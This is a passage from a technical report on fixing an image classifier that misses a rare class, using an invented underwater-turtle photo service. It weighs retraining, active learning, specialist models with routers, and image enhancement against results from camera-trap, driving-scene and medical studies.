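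Balanced Softmax would help the diving clubs' service if the classifier misses turtles because they are rare in the training set, though the classifier would probably also label more fish as turtles. It would not remove a learned association between water and another class. If the training set has equal numbers of rays and turtles, the counts cancel and the formula is the same as ordinary softmax, even if nearly all the underwater pictures show rays.

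### Poor images and missing species

Even with the improved recipe and training images from every period, the model did worse than unmodified BioCLIP 2 at 72 of the 546 cameras. At the 16 cameras where the shortfall was between 5 and 10 points, Jeon and colleagues attribute it to blurred, noisy or badly exposed images. At the six with a shortfall of more than 10 points, the training and test images differed sharply. Some cameras had mostly daytime images for training and mostly night images for testing. Training on labelled, well-lit photographs may therefore make a model worse at classifying dark ones, even from the same location.

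It is less certain that training on poor images does harm, because Jeon and colleagues did not repeat the training without them. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found that training on images with less certain labels improved accuracy, especially on difficult images, but not on other datasets. The improvement is a reason to keep hazy photographs in the training set for a class that the model misidentifies in haze, if people can still identify the animal.

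Retraining can also make a classifier worse at recognising classes that have no new images. In a separate experiment on ten cameras, Jeon and colleagues added species with fewer than ten images in a period to the test set but not to the training set.

| Training | Without the rare species | With the rare species |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Recipe on past images | 83.7% | 73.4% |
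| Recipe on images from every period | 88.3% | 66.8% |

The model trained most on common species had the highest score when rare species were excluded from the score and the lowest when they were included. Developers who add only turtle images should therefore also check recall for the other classes.

Some of this loss may be reversible. Jeon and colleagues tried raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in the training images, and averaging the retrained network's parameters with the original ones. Across 50 cameras, these corrections raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7% and 83.2% respectively. But they chose the strength of each correction using the future test images, so a working system would probably gain less.

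### Deciding when to retrain

An operator would like to know whether an update will help before paying for labels. Jeon and colleagues tested two simple rules for deciding this on a set of cases. Updating was the better choice in half of the cases, and keeping the old model was better in the other half. One rule was to update when the model's confidence on the new images was low. The other was to update when the new images' features were far from those of earlier labelled images. Both rules were right 47% to 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

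Updating the model when the old one was better lowered average accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%, and skipping the update when the new model was better gave 64.6% instead of 89.6%.

The rules probably failed because they measure how unusual the current images are, whereas the benefit of an update also depends on the next period's images. For example, a month of snow may look unusual and trigger an update just before the thaw. The rules also give no indication of whether the new labels will include enough animals of each species.

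Waiting for more labels may improve results. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, a model whose training stopped after the first quarter of the periods scored 73.1% on later ones, compared with 76.2% for a model that was never retrained. A model whose training stopped after three quarters scored 82.7%. These averages cover different test periods, so part of the difference may come from the images.

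When a single class is failing, it is safer to train the new model but delay deciding whether to use it. The developers could hold back the most recent labelled photographs, compare the old and new models on them class by class, and release the new one only if turtle recall rises without a serious loss in other classes.

### When added images do harm

New images can lower accuracy even when they come from the same source as the test images. *When More is Less* (2023) compared models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on data from two. Adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group in 43% of cases, even though the models were tested on data from that hospital. The paper attributes such losses to spurious correlations introduced by combining the data. For example, if one hospital has many more cases of a disease, a model can use signs that an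 image came from that hospital as evidence of the disease.

The same thing could happen to the service with a label for rays. Suppose its original training set, in which most rays but few turtles are underwater, has 1,000 images of each animal. The developers could add images in several ways:

| Training set | Underwater rays | Underwater turtles | Surface rays | Surface turtles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
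| Original | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Add 1,700 underwater turtles | 900 | 1,800 | 100 | 900 |
| Add 800 underwater turtles | 900 | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| Add 800 underwater turtles and 800 surface rays | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

In the original set, an underwater background alone makes "ray" more likely than "turtle" by 9 to 1. Adding 1,700 underwater turtle images changes the odds to 2 to 1 for "turtle", so the classifier may start to mislabel underwater rays. Adding 800 makes the underwater odds even, but a surface background still favours "turtle" by 9 to 1. Only the last option removes the link between background and class both underwater and at the surface, and half of its new images show a class that had drawn no complaints.

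The effect of added data can also differ between places. For each of several hospitals, *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) used the same rule to choose three other hospitals and added their data. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at another, probably because of small samples.

*Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022) uses the term "data externality" for cases where adding randomly chosen training images from one group raises the expected error for another. The paper proves that this loss is avoidable in principle. Developers could train a separate model on fewer images from the first group and use it only for the second, which leaves predictions for all other images unchanged. This requires knowing which group an image belongs to. A program can often recognise an underwater photograph, but it cannot select the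 photographs of turtles before the classifier has identified them.

### Choosing which images to label

Underwater turtles make up 1.6% of the diving clubs' photographs, so developers labelling at random would have to check about 1,250 to find 20. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by using the current model to help choose which images to label. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the images for which the model's predictions are least certain.

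Uncertainty sampling can miss the failing class altogether. If the classifier gives a photograph of a turtle in murky water a score of 0.80 for "fish", uncertainty sampling will prefer any picture whose top two scores are nearly equal. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning to associate a class with its background creates large regions of input space where a model is confident and wrong. Uncertainty sampling leaves images from those regions unlabelled, so the model keeps the association.

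Their alternative uses records of where each image came from, such as the camera, region or hospital:

1. Calculate the model's uncertainty on every unlabelled image.
2. Average it over each source.
3. Take the next batch of images from the source with the highest average, favouring the more uncertain ones.
4. Label them, retrain the model and repeat.

The tests used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label, and tissue slides from five hospitals. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy on the group of digits or the hospital where the classifier did worst.

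| How to choose images | Digits, 70% | Hospitals, 80% | Hospitals, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 106 | 27 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 360 | 34 | 464 |
| Most uncertain images | 736 | 102 | 370 |
| At random | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The digit images favoured the method, because one of the four sources contained all the images that broke the link between colour and label. When Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues mixed the sources, the method's advantage shrank. The hospital result is more realistic, but it gives accuracy for a whole hospital, not for each class.

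A photo service could use the diving club, camera model or region as the source. The method would probably find a club whose pictures are all unusual for the classifier. It could miss a club whose members mostly upload fish photos that the classifier labels with high confidence, because the few turtle photos would hardly affect the average.

The best choice also depends on how many images the developers can label. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) found that choosing representative images works well with few labels, and choosing images the model is uncertain about works better with many. Every existing method it tested did worse than random choice over some range of label counts. *When, Where, How* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, cites earlier research to explain why uncertainty is a poor guide early on, which is that a poorly trained model's estimates of its own uncertainty are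 unreliable. For a first batch of 20 underwater turtle photographs, typical ones are therefore better than the ones the model is least certain about.

A foundation model can also help choose which images to check. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), using such a model's provisional labels gave clearly better results than ordinary active learning on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size and some wrong labels. The benefit was smaller with a weaker foundation model, which could be a problem in murky water. When Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi gave CLIP only the class names, its balanced accuracy was 0.58 on AQUA20 but 0.21 on the Danish fjord images.

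The stratified audit is a simpler way to find turtles. In that example, 40 of the 100 checked underwater photographs labelled "ray" showed turtles, compared with about 15 in 100 underwater photographs overall. Finding 100 more turtles would take about 250 checks in the "ray" group and about 660 at random. The classifier mislabelled every turtle in the "ray" group, so the developers would still need a random sample to measure recall. The 150 checked photographs without turtles belong in the training set too. If most of them show rays, they will help keep the retrained classifier from labelling every blue picture a turtle.

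## What happened when specialist models or image correction were added

Retraining a classifier on new images can change its answers for every class, and in several trials it made some answers worse. Without changing the classifier, developers can instead add a specialist model for the photographs it handles badly, or a program that corrects those photographs first.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a router with one model per image condition. The router measures a property of each photograph, such as its colour, and sends the photograph to the matching model. Developers can retrain each model separately, but if the router makes a mistake, the photograph goes to a model that was not trained on that condition.

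Another design adds a second model that rechecks only the labels the classifier often confuses. In the stratified audit, the classifier labelled 240 of 400 underwater turtles correctly and 160 as "ray". If a second model rechecked all 650 underwater photographs labelled "turtle" or "ray", and correctly identified 90% of the turtles and 90% of the other animals, turtle recall would rise from 60% to 90% and precision would fall only from 96% to 94%.

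The same model would suit the diving clubs' service less well, because the service labels most of the turtles it misses as "fish". Using the model to recheck every "fish" and "sea turtle" label would raise turtle recall from 35% to 86%. But it would also leave 268 fish labelled as turtles, so precision would fall from 70% to at most 39%.

In a mixture of experts, the router is a trained network called a gate. For an image $x$, the output is

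$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and the gate sets the weights $w_i(x)$, which usually add up to 1. Developers can train the gate and the experts together, so nobody has to write a rule for what counts as underwater. *C2FXNet* (2026), a detector for bad weather, blends experts for fog, darkness and clear conditions inside one network.

The fourth design corrects a photograph's colour, contrast or brightness and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. It needs no new labels for the animals.

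### The Texas trail cameras

*An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues, 2020) describes a router with two specialists, built for the Texas Parks and Wildlife Department. The department's motion-triggered cameras, aimed at water fountains that attract wildlife, took about 700,000 photographs in the first year, and one person needed about nine months to sort them. The system's first task was to separate photographs with an animal from empty ones.

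Networks trained on other wildlife-camera collections reported an animal in nearly every empty photograph. When the researchers digitally erased the fountain from these photographs, the networks began to label them correctly, so the fountain had probably caused the false reports. The researchers therefore trained new models on the department's own photographs.

An infrared flash lit the scene at night and produced nearly grey pictures. The router therefore chose between the day and night models using hue, a measure of colour, which was near zero at night and high by day. Each model was an Xception network pretrained on ImageNet. The day model needed two steps that the night model did not. The researchers cropped each daytime picture to the area around the fountain so that small birds would still be visible after the program shrank it. They also chose empty photographs from throughout the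 day to cover the moving shadows.

| | Day model | Night model |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 1,846 from 3 sites | 736 from 8 sites |
| Animal photographs labelled correctly | 346 of 398 (87%) | 149 of 150 (99%) |
| Empty photographs labelled correctly | 809 of 841 (96%) | 144 of 150 (96%) |

Moallem and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 96% for the two specialists and 91% for a single Xception network trained on both sets. The 96% appears to be the unweighted average of the two specialists' accuracies, 94% and 98%. Pooling the photographs in the table gives 1,448 correct out of 1,539, or 94%. If the 91% is also a pooled figure, the specialists' advantage was about three points rather than five.

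The three-point gap is probably not due to chance in which photographs were tested, but it might be due to random variation in training, because the paper reports only one result for each design. The paper also doesn't report separate day and night results for the combined network, so the gain could have come entirely from one of the two conditions.

The task was easier than the turtle service's in two ways. It had only two classes, so the specialists did not have to tell similar animals apart. The router was unusually reliable because grey infrared pictures look nothing like daytime colour photographs. A rule that identified underwater photographs by their blue cast would miss turtles in a brown, silty harbour and might wrongly include photographs of beaches at dusk.

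### Two years later

To measure how the system's performance changed over time, the researchers trained it on photographs from July 2017 and tested it on photographs from 2019. The day model's specificity (the share of empty photographs it labelled correctly) fell by 19.8 points to 77.7%, while the night model's fell by 0.1 points to 95.8%. Sensitivity (recall on the animal photographs) fell by 5.4 points by day and 4.2 at night.

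Plants had grown, and rocks and fountains had moved. These changes were clearly visible by day, but at night the infrared flash washed out most of the background. The day model was also a specialist, so the night model's stability probably came more from the flash than from specialisation.

Moallem and colleagues designed a trigger to decide when the day model needed retraining:

1. Average all of a site's photographs from one day. Animals and moving shadows largely disappear, while plants, rocks and the fountain remain.
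2. Compare this average with the average for each day in the training set, using 25 overlapping windows. The similarity of each pair of windows is $s = (\sigma_{xy}+C)/(\sigma_x\sigma_y+C)$, where $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of their pixel values, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations, and $C$ is a small constant.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the 25 similarities.
4. If it exceeds 0.1 for every day in the training set, add a sample of the new photographs and retrain.

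The researchers chose the limit of 0.1 after inspecting 602 pairs of averages by eye. They then demonstrated the trigger on two days. For a day in July 2019, all eight comparisons exceeded the limit, and the old model had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 60%. After retraining, both were 100% on the same images. Some of those images may have been in the new training set, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on unseen images. For a day in July 2017, the closest comparison gave 0.03, so retraining was not triggered. Specificity that day was 95%, but sensitivity was only 81%.

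Both recommendations were reasonable, but two days are too few to show that the trigger works, and the simple retraining rules that Jeon and colleagues tested later did no better than chance. The formula is also insensitive to haze. If haze halves every difference in brightness, the covariance and the product of the standard deviations shrink together, so $s$ hardly changes. Even if the similarity fell to 0.5 in every window, the standard deviation of the 25 values would be zero. The trigger is better suited to a fixed camera whose scenery changes in places than to a photo service that receives pictures from everywhere.

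### Tigers, leopards and two kinds of fish

In *WhoAml*, Pucci, Shankaraiah and colleagues (2020) also separated day from night, using camera-trap photographs from southern India. Their models for detecting whether a photograph contained an animal were 95.3% accurate by day and 90.7% at night. A model for all photographs was 90.8% accurate according to the paper's text and 93.3% according to its table. Each model was tested on a different set of photographs, so these figures do not show whether a specialist model would beat the mixed one on the same pictures. Accuracy was lower at night, unlike in Texas. The cameras used a flash in both places, but the night model here also had far fewer training images than the day model.

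Pucci and colleagues also tried running an animal detector before the network that named the species:

| Species | Species network alone | With an animal detector first |
|---|---|---|
| Muntjac (a small deer) | 74% | 96% |
| Chital (a spotted deer) | 84% | 95% |
| Elephant | 96% | 85% |
| Wild pig | 93% | 76% |
| Average of all ten species | 91.4% | 91.0% |

The average hardly changed, but individual species gained or lost up to 22 points. A developer who added such a stage to help one failing class could easily make another worse without noticing. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's confusion matrix for the species network implies a recall of 98% for chital. A different single network, which learned to give more weight to the most informative regions of each picture, scored between 97% and 99% on every species.

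*Ensemble-Based Fish Species Recognition in Challenging Underwater Environments* (2025) combined two versions of YOLO to tell apart two similar fish, saithe and pollock. The researchers enlarged the training set to 4,002 images by pasting cropped fish onto varied seabeds. Combining the detectors improved recall by 2.9% and precision by 2.5% when they had to name the species. Both detectors did the whole task on every image, so the ensemble had no router or specialists. The gain came from averaging models that make somewhat different mistakes.

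### Day and night specialists against a joint model

Larger comparisons from 2026 mostly favour a single model trained on all conditions. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on BDD100K, a large set of driving images. They trained one specialist on 25,174 daytime images, another on 25,174 night images, and a joint model on both sets. For the mixture, they kept the two specialists fixed and trained a gate to weight their outputs. The table gives mean average precision on 3,929 night images for four of the eight set-ups.

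| Detector | Joint model | Night specialist | Day specialist | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 45.8% | 43.2% | 34.9% | 43.8% |
| YOLOv7x, pretrained | 57.1% | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| YOLOv9-S | 50.3% | 46.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| YOLOv9-E | 56.0% | 53.4% | 51.2% | 55.4% |

The night specialist did worse than the joint model on night images in all eight set-ups, by 2.1 to 4.0 points. On day images, the day specialist and the joint model differed by at most 0.7 points. The mixture also did worse than the joint model on night images in every set-up, despite having twice as many parameters. Over all the images, including dawn and dusk, it did better than the joint model in only one set-up.

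The joint model was trained on twice as many images as either specialist, which may explain its lead. Training a joint model on 25,000 mixed images would have separated the effect of specialisation from that of the extra data. But for a developer with a fixed number of labelled images, having fewer to train each model is one of the disadvantages of using specialists.

The gate learned to favour the night specialist for night images without any day or night labels. Training it to follow those labels gave slightly worse results. Pavlitska and colleagues also tried a separate gate for each class, which lowered the score on night images from 55.0% to 53.3%.

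Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, made a similar comparison for four conditions. Their networks assign every pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, and the score is average overlap, as in the SUIM experiment. These are the results for a small network called SeaFormer-B:

| Training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist for each condition | 75.4% | 52.0% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
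| One model for all four | 76.0% | 54.7% | 69.1% | 70.8% |

Here too, each specialist had fewer training images than the joint model. The gap at night was much wider for some other networks, reaching 12 points for DDRNet. With that network, the joint model did better at night on 15 of the 19 classes, scoring about 70% for cars compared with 40% for the night specialist. The specialist did better on the other four (trucks, riders, motorcycles and open ground) by 1 to 5 points. A specialist can therefore help a few classes even when its average is much lower, which only a class-by-class comparison would show.

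Leta and colleagues also tested every specialist on the other conditions, which shows how much a routing mistake can lower the score. With another network, BiSeNetV2, the fog specialist scored 71.9% on foggy scenes and the night specialist scored 50.4%. If a router sent 10% of the foggy pictures to the night specialist, the fog score would fall by roughly two points, which is more than many specialists gain.

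*AW-MoE* (2026), a system that locates objects in three dimensions using a camera and a laser scanner, addresses both problems. It trains every expert on all kinds of weather before specialising it, so that no expert is trained only on a few foggy scenes. Its router identifies the weather from the camera image with about 99% accuracy. A router that used the laser data often failed in fog, snow and overcast conditions, and made detection much less accurate.

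Of these results, only the Texas one favours separate models for whole-image classification. Its training sets were small, its network was older, and its day and night pictures differed more than they would on a lit street. The 2026 comparisons are larger and more consistent, but they cover street scenes, and none tests a class that fails in only one condition. If the classifier misses turtles because it associates water with rays, an underwater specialist might help, since all its training images would show water whatever the class, though it would still need enough images of underwater turtles to learn from.

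### Correcting underwater photographs

Underwater image enhancement usually makes photographs look better to people but often does not improve recognition. In *Beneath the Surface*, Awad, Saleem and colleagues (2024) applied nine enhancement methods to the full RUOD dataset of 14,000 photographs in ten classes. They trained a separate YOLO-NAS detector on the original photographs and on each enhanced version. The table gives average precision on a strict scale that also depends on how accurate the bounding boxes are.

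| Version | Appearance | All classes | Turtle | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| AutoEnh | Vivid, little haze | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| TUDA | Among the most pleasing | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| PCDE | Very foggy | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| TEBCF | Sharp but noisy | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ICSP | Overexposed | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

None of the nine correction methods beat the original photographs overall, and none helped with turtles. Scores for jellyfish rose by up to three points. Appearance was a poor guide to performance, since the foggy-looking PCDE pictures did as well as the attractive TUDA ones. The TEBCF pictures had some of the best scores on automatic measures of image quality, but the detector trained on them did worse than most. On 414 much murkier photographs of plants from the Great Lakes, the originals again scored highest, at 0.38.

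Some individual photographs did benefit, and those the researchers examined were mostly of low or medium quality. When they picked the best of the ten versions of each RUOD photograph with hindsight, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.77. This gain overstates what a working system could achieve, because such a system would have to choose a version without knowing the right answer. Each version also had its own detector, so taking the best of ten results would raise the score even if the enhancement had only random effects.

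Enhancement can harm detection by altering edges. According to Awad and colleagues, *Is Underwater Image Enhancement All Object Detectors Need?* (2023) gave this explanation for an increase in false detections on enhanced pictures. Nabahirwa and colleagues likewise concluded that enhancement helps only when it doesn't add false structure. In one of their examples, a detector found a sea cucumber in the original photograph with 0.92 confidence, missed it after they added noise, and found it again in an enhanced version with 0.89 confidence.

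*RPL-UIE* (2026), a newer method designed to correct colour while preserving the content of the picture, produced a modest gain. Retraining and testing a YOLOv9s detector on enhanced photographs from UDD, another underwater dataset, raised its average precision from 63.0% to 65.4%, the best result among the methods compared. The detector still missed animals in low-contrast areas.

All these detectors had trained on underwater photographs. Correction might help a classifier trained on clear pictures more, because it makes new photographs look more like the training pictures. Results with synthetic fog support this. BiSeNetV2 scored 69.1% on clear street scenes and 54.2% in dense fog. When Leta and colleagues put a fog-removal network in front of it, it scored 71.5% with one such network and 72.3% with another. Both figures are higher than the original score on clear scenes, so further training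 probably accounts for part of the gain. The synthetic fog was also regular, which makes it easier to remove than real murk.

Earlier work that Awad and colleagues review is less encouraging. A 2019 study of classifiers found that removing synthetic damage from images did not recover the lost accuracy. A 2020 study of underwater detectors found that restoring images did not help in familiar surroundings but made detection more reliable in new ones.

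Leta and colleagues got their best result, 74.2% in dense fog, by training part of the network to reconstruct the clear version of each foggy scene, which pushed it towards features that survive fog. They removed the reconstruction layers after training, so the model did not correct any pictures in use. Without the reconstruction task, the average score over three densities of fog fell from 75.4% to 66.7%. The method needs pairs of clear and degraded images, which developers could make by adding simulated water to surface photographs of turtles.

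### Correcting dark photographs

One test on dark photographs closely matches the turtle service's problem. It uses CODaN, which contains photographs in ten classes, with training images taken by day and test images taken both by day and at night. *Boosting Fidelity for Pre-Trained-Diffusion-Based Low-Light Image Enhancement via Condition Refinement* (2025) used this dataset to test brightening methods based on diffusion models, which generate images from learned patterns. These models can invent plausible detail, which is the risk Qiu describes. A refinement that kept the output more faithful to the original scene improved classification.

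*A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) found that better visual quality does not necessarily bring better performance on tasks such as classification. One method, MPC-Net, greatly improved how pictures looked but improved classification only modestly. The review suggests that enhancement designed for human eyes may suppress features that a classifier needs.

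Developers can instead tune the correction to the model that will use it. *Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (2025) did this for estimating a person's pose and for labelling every pixel of a scene. Recognition improved more than with other methods, although the corrected pictures sometimes contained visible flaws. Pictures corrected for one model had a greenish tint, but the tint and other characteristics changed with the recognition model. A photo service using this approach would therefore probably have to retune its correction after replacing its classifier.

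## Choosing between new data and a specialist model

Suppose the photo service with a label for rays has grown to 100,000 photographs a month. Of these, 10,000 are underwater, including 4,000 of turtles. The classifier's recall on the underwater turtles is still 0.60, so it misses 1,600 a month and labels most of them "ray". (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the turtle case.) The developers can collect new labelled images or add a specialist model. Five checks, with the cheapest first, help them choose:

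1. Ask experts to name the animals in photographs that the classifier got wrong.
2. Label a small pilot set, retrain the classifier and compare it with the old one class by class.
3. Estimate how many more labels the target recall needs.
4. Train a specialist on the same labels and test whether it beats the retrained classifier underwater.
5. Subtract the errors that the router would add, then compare the costs.

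### Whether experts can name the animal

Two experts separately examine 100 photographs of turtles that the classifier missed, without seeing its labels. The true labels have to come from another source, such as a clearer picture from the same burst. If the experts recognise only 50 of the turtles, then the turtle is unrecognisable in about 800 of the 1,600 photographs misclassified each month. In that case, neither new data nor a specialist model could raise recall much above 0.80.

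Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the uncertainty that arises when a picture does not determine its label Bayes noise. Even a perfect classifier will sometimes be wrong about such pictures unless it declines to answer. The service would need to get a better picture, for example by asking the diver for a closer or brighter one, or answer "unsure".

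Expert opinion is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi note that experts identifying marine species often agree less than 80% of the time, although turtles and rays are easier to tell apart than similar species. In the dark-room experiments, a network recognised some pictures that people would struggle to see. Still, if the experts cannot recognise most of the missed turtles, the developers should improve the pictures before paying for labels. Suppose the experts recognise 95 of the 100.

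### A small labelled pilot

The original training set had 100 underwater photographs of turtles. The developers add 125 more, along with underwater photographs of other animals and some photographs of rays at the surface, so that the classifier does not learn to associate water with turtles. Recall on a separate test set of underwater turtle photographs rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

They also need to check accuracy on the surface photographs. If it fell by 0.9 percentage points across 90,000 photographs a month, the extra 810 errors would outweigh the 800 avoided by raising turtle recall to 0.80.

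Testing both models on the same photographs makes a small loss of accuracy easier to detect. If the developers use 2,000 surface photographs and exactly one model is right on 60 of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. With a separate set of 2,000 for each model, it would be about 0.8 points.

Average confidence can't replace this test, because Jeon and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between it and accuracy across their wildlife cameras.

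### How many labels a target needs

Developers can fit a curve to the pilot results and extend it to the target. A common choice is a power law,

$$r(n) = \alpha - \frac{\beta}{n^{\gamma}}$$

where $r(n)$ is the recall with $n$ training images of the class in that condition, $\alpha$ is the ceiling that recall approaches, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how far below the ceiling it starts and how quickly it rises.

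If the developers assume a ceiling of 0.90, the two recall results (0.60 with 100 underwater turtles and 0.70 with 225) give $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The curve reaches 0.80 at 900 turtles, which is 675 more than the pilot training set has. But even with 400 test turtles, the measured recall could easily be off by three points, which would change this estimate substantially. If the true recall after the pilot is 0.73, the curve reaches 0.80 at about 480 turtles, and if it is 0.67, at about 2,860.

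Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same problem in real data. A network needed 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The curves' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of how many images the network needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000. When fitted to only a tenth of ImageNet, the curve that predicted accuracy best would have led developers to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round.

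Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming slightly above the real target by a margin learned from an earlier task. In simulations with both measures, three of the four curves led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. Most of the tests used average scores over all classes, but a test with a target for a single class showed the same trends.

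A good pretrained model may need far fewer labels, but the estimated number depends heavily on the model. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray results from at most 50 positive cases of each of 21 conditions. They estimated how many cases each model would need to score 0.90 at ranking X-rays with a condition above those without it. For fluid around the heart, the estimates were 79 cases with one foundation model, 5,486 with another, 98,922 with a third and over a million with ResNet-50.

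Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases are often enough to predict the final score. The average error fell quickly up to that point, but some individual estimates look doubtful. For collapsed lung tissue, the best model's curve reached 0.90 at 67 cases, while its measured score with all available cases was 0.81. The fitting procedure also excluded ceilings below 0.80, so it could not identify a condition that the model would never learn well.

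*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) presents a method for ruling out hopeless options in advance. The study compared strategies for choosing medical images to label, using a pilot of 15% to 30% of the planned labels. The method drops any strategy whose predicted ceiling is below the target, then estimates how many labels each remaining strategy needs and how much that number changes if the target is five points higher or lower.

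On fetal ultrasound images, the recommended option needed an estimated 435 labels to reach 85% accuracy, compared with 684 for random choice and 2,418 for the worst option. The predicted accuracy ceilings were less useful. On skin lesion images, most were between 93% and 100%, which is too high to rule out much of anything, and labelling the whole training set of about 5,000 images gave only about 75%. This does not strictly refute the predictions, because a ceiling describes accuracy with unlimited data.

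The estimates were also sensitive to the target. For brain scans, random selection needed an estimated 1,800 labels to reach 95%, and moving the target within the five-point range changed that estimate by 7,107 labels, more than the whole training set. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of such methods, also says that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy.

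The turtle service's developers should therefore treat 675 as a rough guide. They could label 200 more turtles, measure recall again and refit the curve. If recall levels off well below 0.80, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to be worth their cost.

### Whether a specialist beats a joint model

A specialist also needs labelled data, including photographs of the rays, fish and other animals it must distinguish from turtles underwater. Any labels bought for it could also train the general classifier, so developers can compare the two fairly by training both on the same new labels and testing them on the same underwater photographs. If the specialist does no better, they can drop it and avoid building a router.

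In the 2026 comparisons on street scenes, models trained on all conditions usually beat the specialists. A medical study suggests that specialist models are especially risky for weak classes. In *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging* (2026), a system that explicitly routed images to experts did no better than a single network on any of the weakest 20% of classes. The score for one class of brain scan fell from 0.727 to zero, probably because the experts could not learn from other kinds of image.

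A system that learned its own routing did better than the single network in all 11 anatomical groups. However, without pretraining it sent 93.6% of the images to one expert, so developers who train a router this way should check that it distributes images among the experts.

### The net gain after routing mistakes

Suppose the turtle specialist passes this test, with a recall of 0.88 on underwater turtles compared with 0.80 for the retrained classifier. Its net gain is the number of errors it fixes on correctly routed photographs, less the number it adds on misrouted ones:

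$$G = N_t\,h\,(r_s - r_0) - N_o\,m\,(a_0 - a_s)$$

- $N_t$ is the number of underwater turtles, and $h$ is the share of them that the router sends to the specialist.
- $r_s$ and $r_0$ are the recalls of the specialist and the original classifier on those turtles.
- $N_o$ is the number of surface photographs, and $m$ is the share that the router sends to the specialist by mistake.
- $a_0$ and $a_s$ are the accuracies of the original classifier and the specialist on surface photographs.

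If the router catches 95% of underwater photographs, the specialist fixes 4,000 × 0.95 × 0.28 = 1,064 errors a month. If the router also sends 2% of the 90,000 surface photographs to the specialist, those 1,800 photographs are classified with 70% accuracy instead of 93%, which adds 414 errors. The net gain is then 650 fixed errors a month, compared with 800 from new data that raises turtle recall to 0.80.

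| Option | Errors fixed | Errors added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data, recall 0.80 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Specialist, router catches 95% and misdirects 2% | 1,064 | 414 | 650 |
| Specialist, router catches 95% and misdirects 1% | 1,064 | 207 | 857 |
| Specialist, router catches 85% and misdirects 0.5% | 952 | 104 | 848 |

The specialist beats new data only if

$$m < \frac{1{,}064 - 800}{90{,}000 \times 0.23} \approx 1.3\%$$

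The limit is strict because surface photographs outnumber underwater ones by nine to one. A more cautious router can be better even though it misses more turtles, as the last row of the table shows.

The formula leaves out the other 6,000 underwater photographs, so it holds only if the specialist and the original classifier do equally well on them. If the specialist mislabels an extra 5% of the 5,700 that reach it, it adds 285 errors. That would outweigh its advantage over new data, which is 264 fewer errors when no surface photographs are misdirected.

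The developers could also use the retrained classifier for every photograph that the router does not send to the specialist. It would recognise 80% of the turtles that the router misses, which would raise the number of errors fixed to 1,104 and the break-even rate to about 1.5%.

Some routers are accurate enough. In *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026), a small network sorted images as general, geospatial, medical or facial with 99.5% accuracy. A turtle router with a 0.5% error rate in each direction would give a net gain of about 1,010. But those four kinds of image, like the day and night pictures from the Texas trail cameras, are easier to tell apart than underwater and surface photographs, so the developers need to measure both error rates on their own pictures.

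A service can avoid a separate router by sending the specialist every photograph on which the general classifier has low confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that this is the best rule when the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every image. A specialist is more likely to be wrong on some images than on others, so the rule might send it a dim photograph of a dog, which it handles worse than the general classifier does. The rule might also fail to send it a photograph of an underwater turtle, because the general classifier confidently labels the turtle "ray".

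A better rule compares the two models' chances of being right on each photograph, but it has to learn those chances from labelled examples. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), one learned rule consistently outperformed a confidence threshold. Another failed badly with a specialist for tissue images, possibly because it had overfitted its training data.

### Labour and unequal costs

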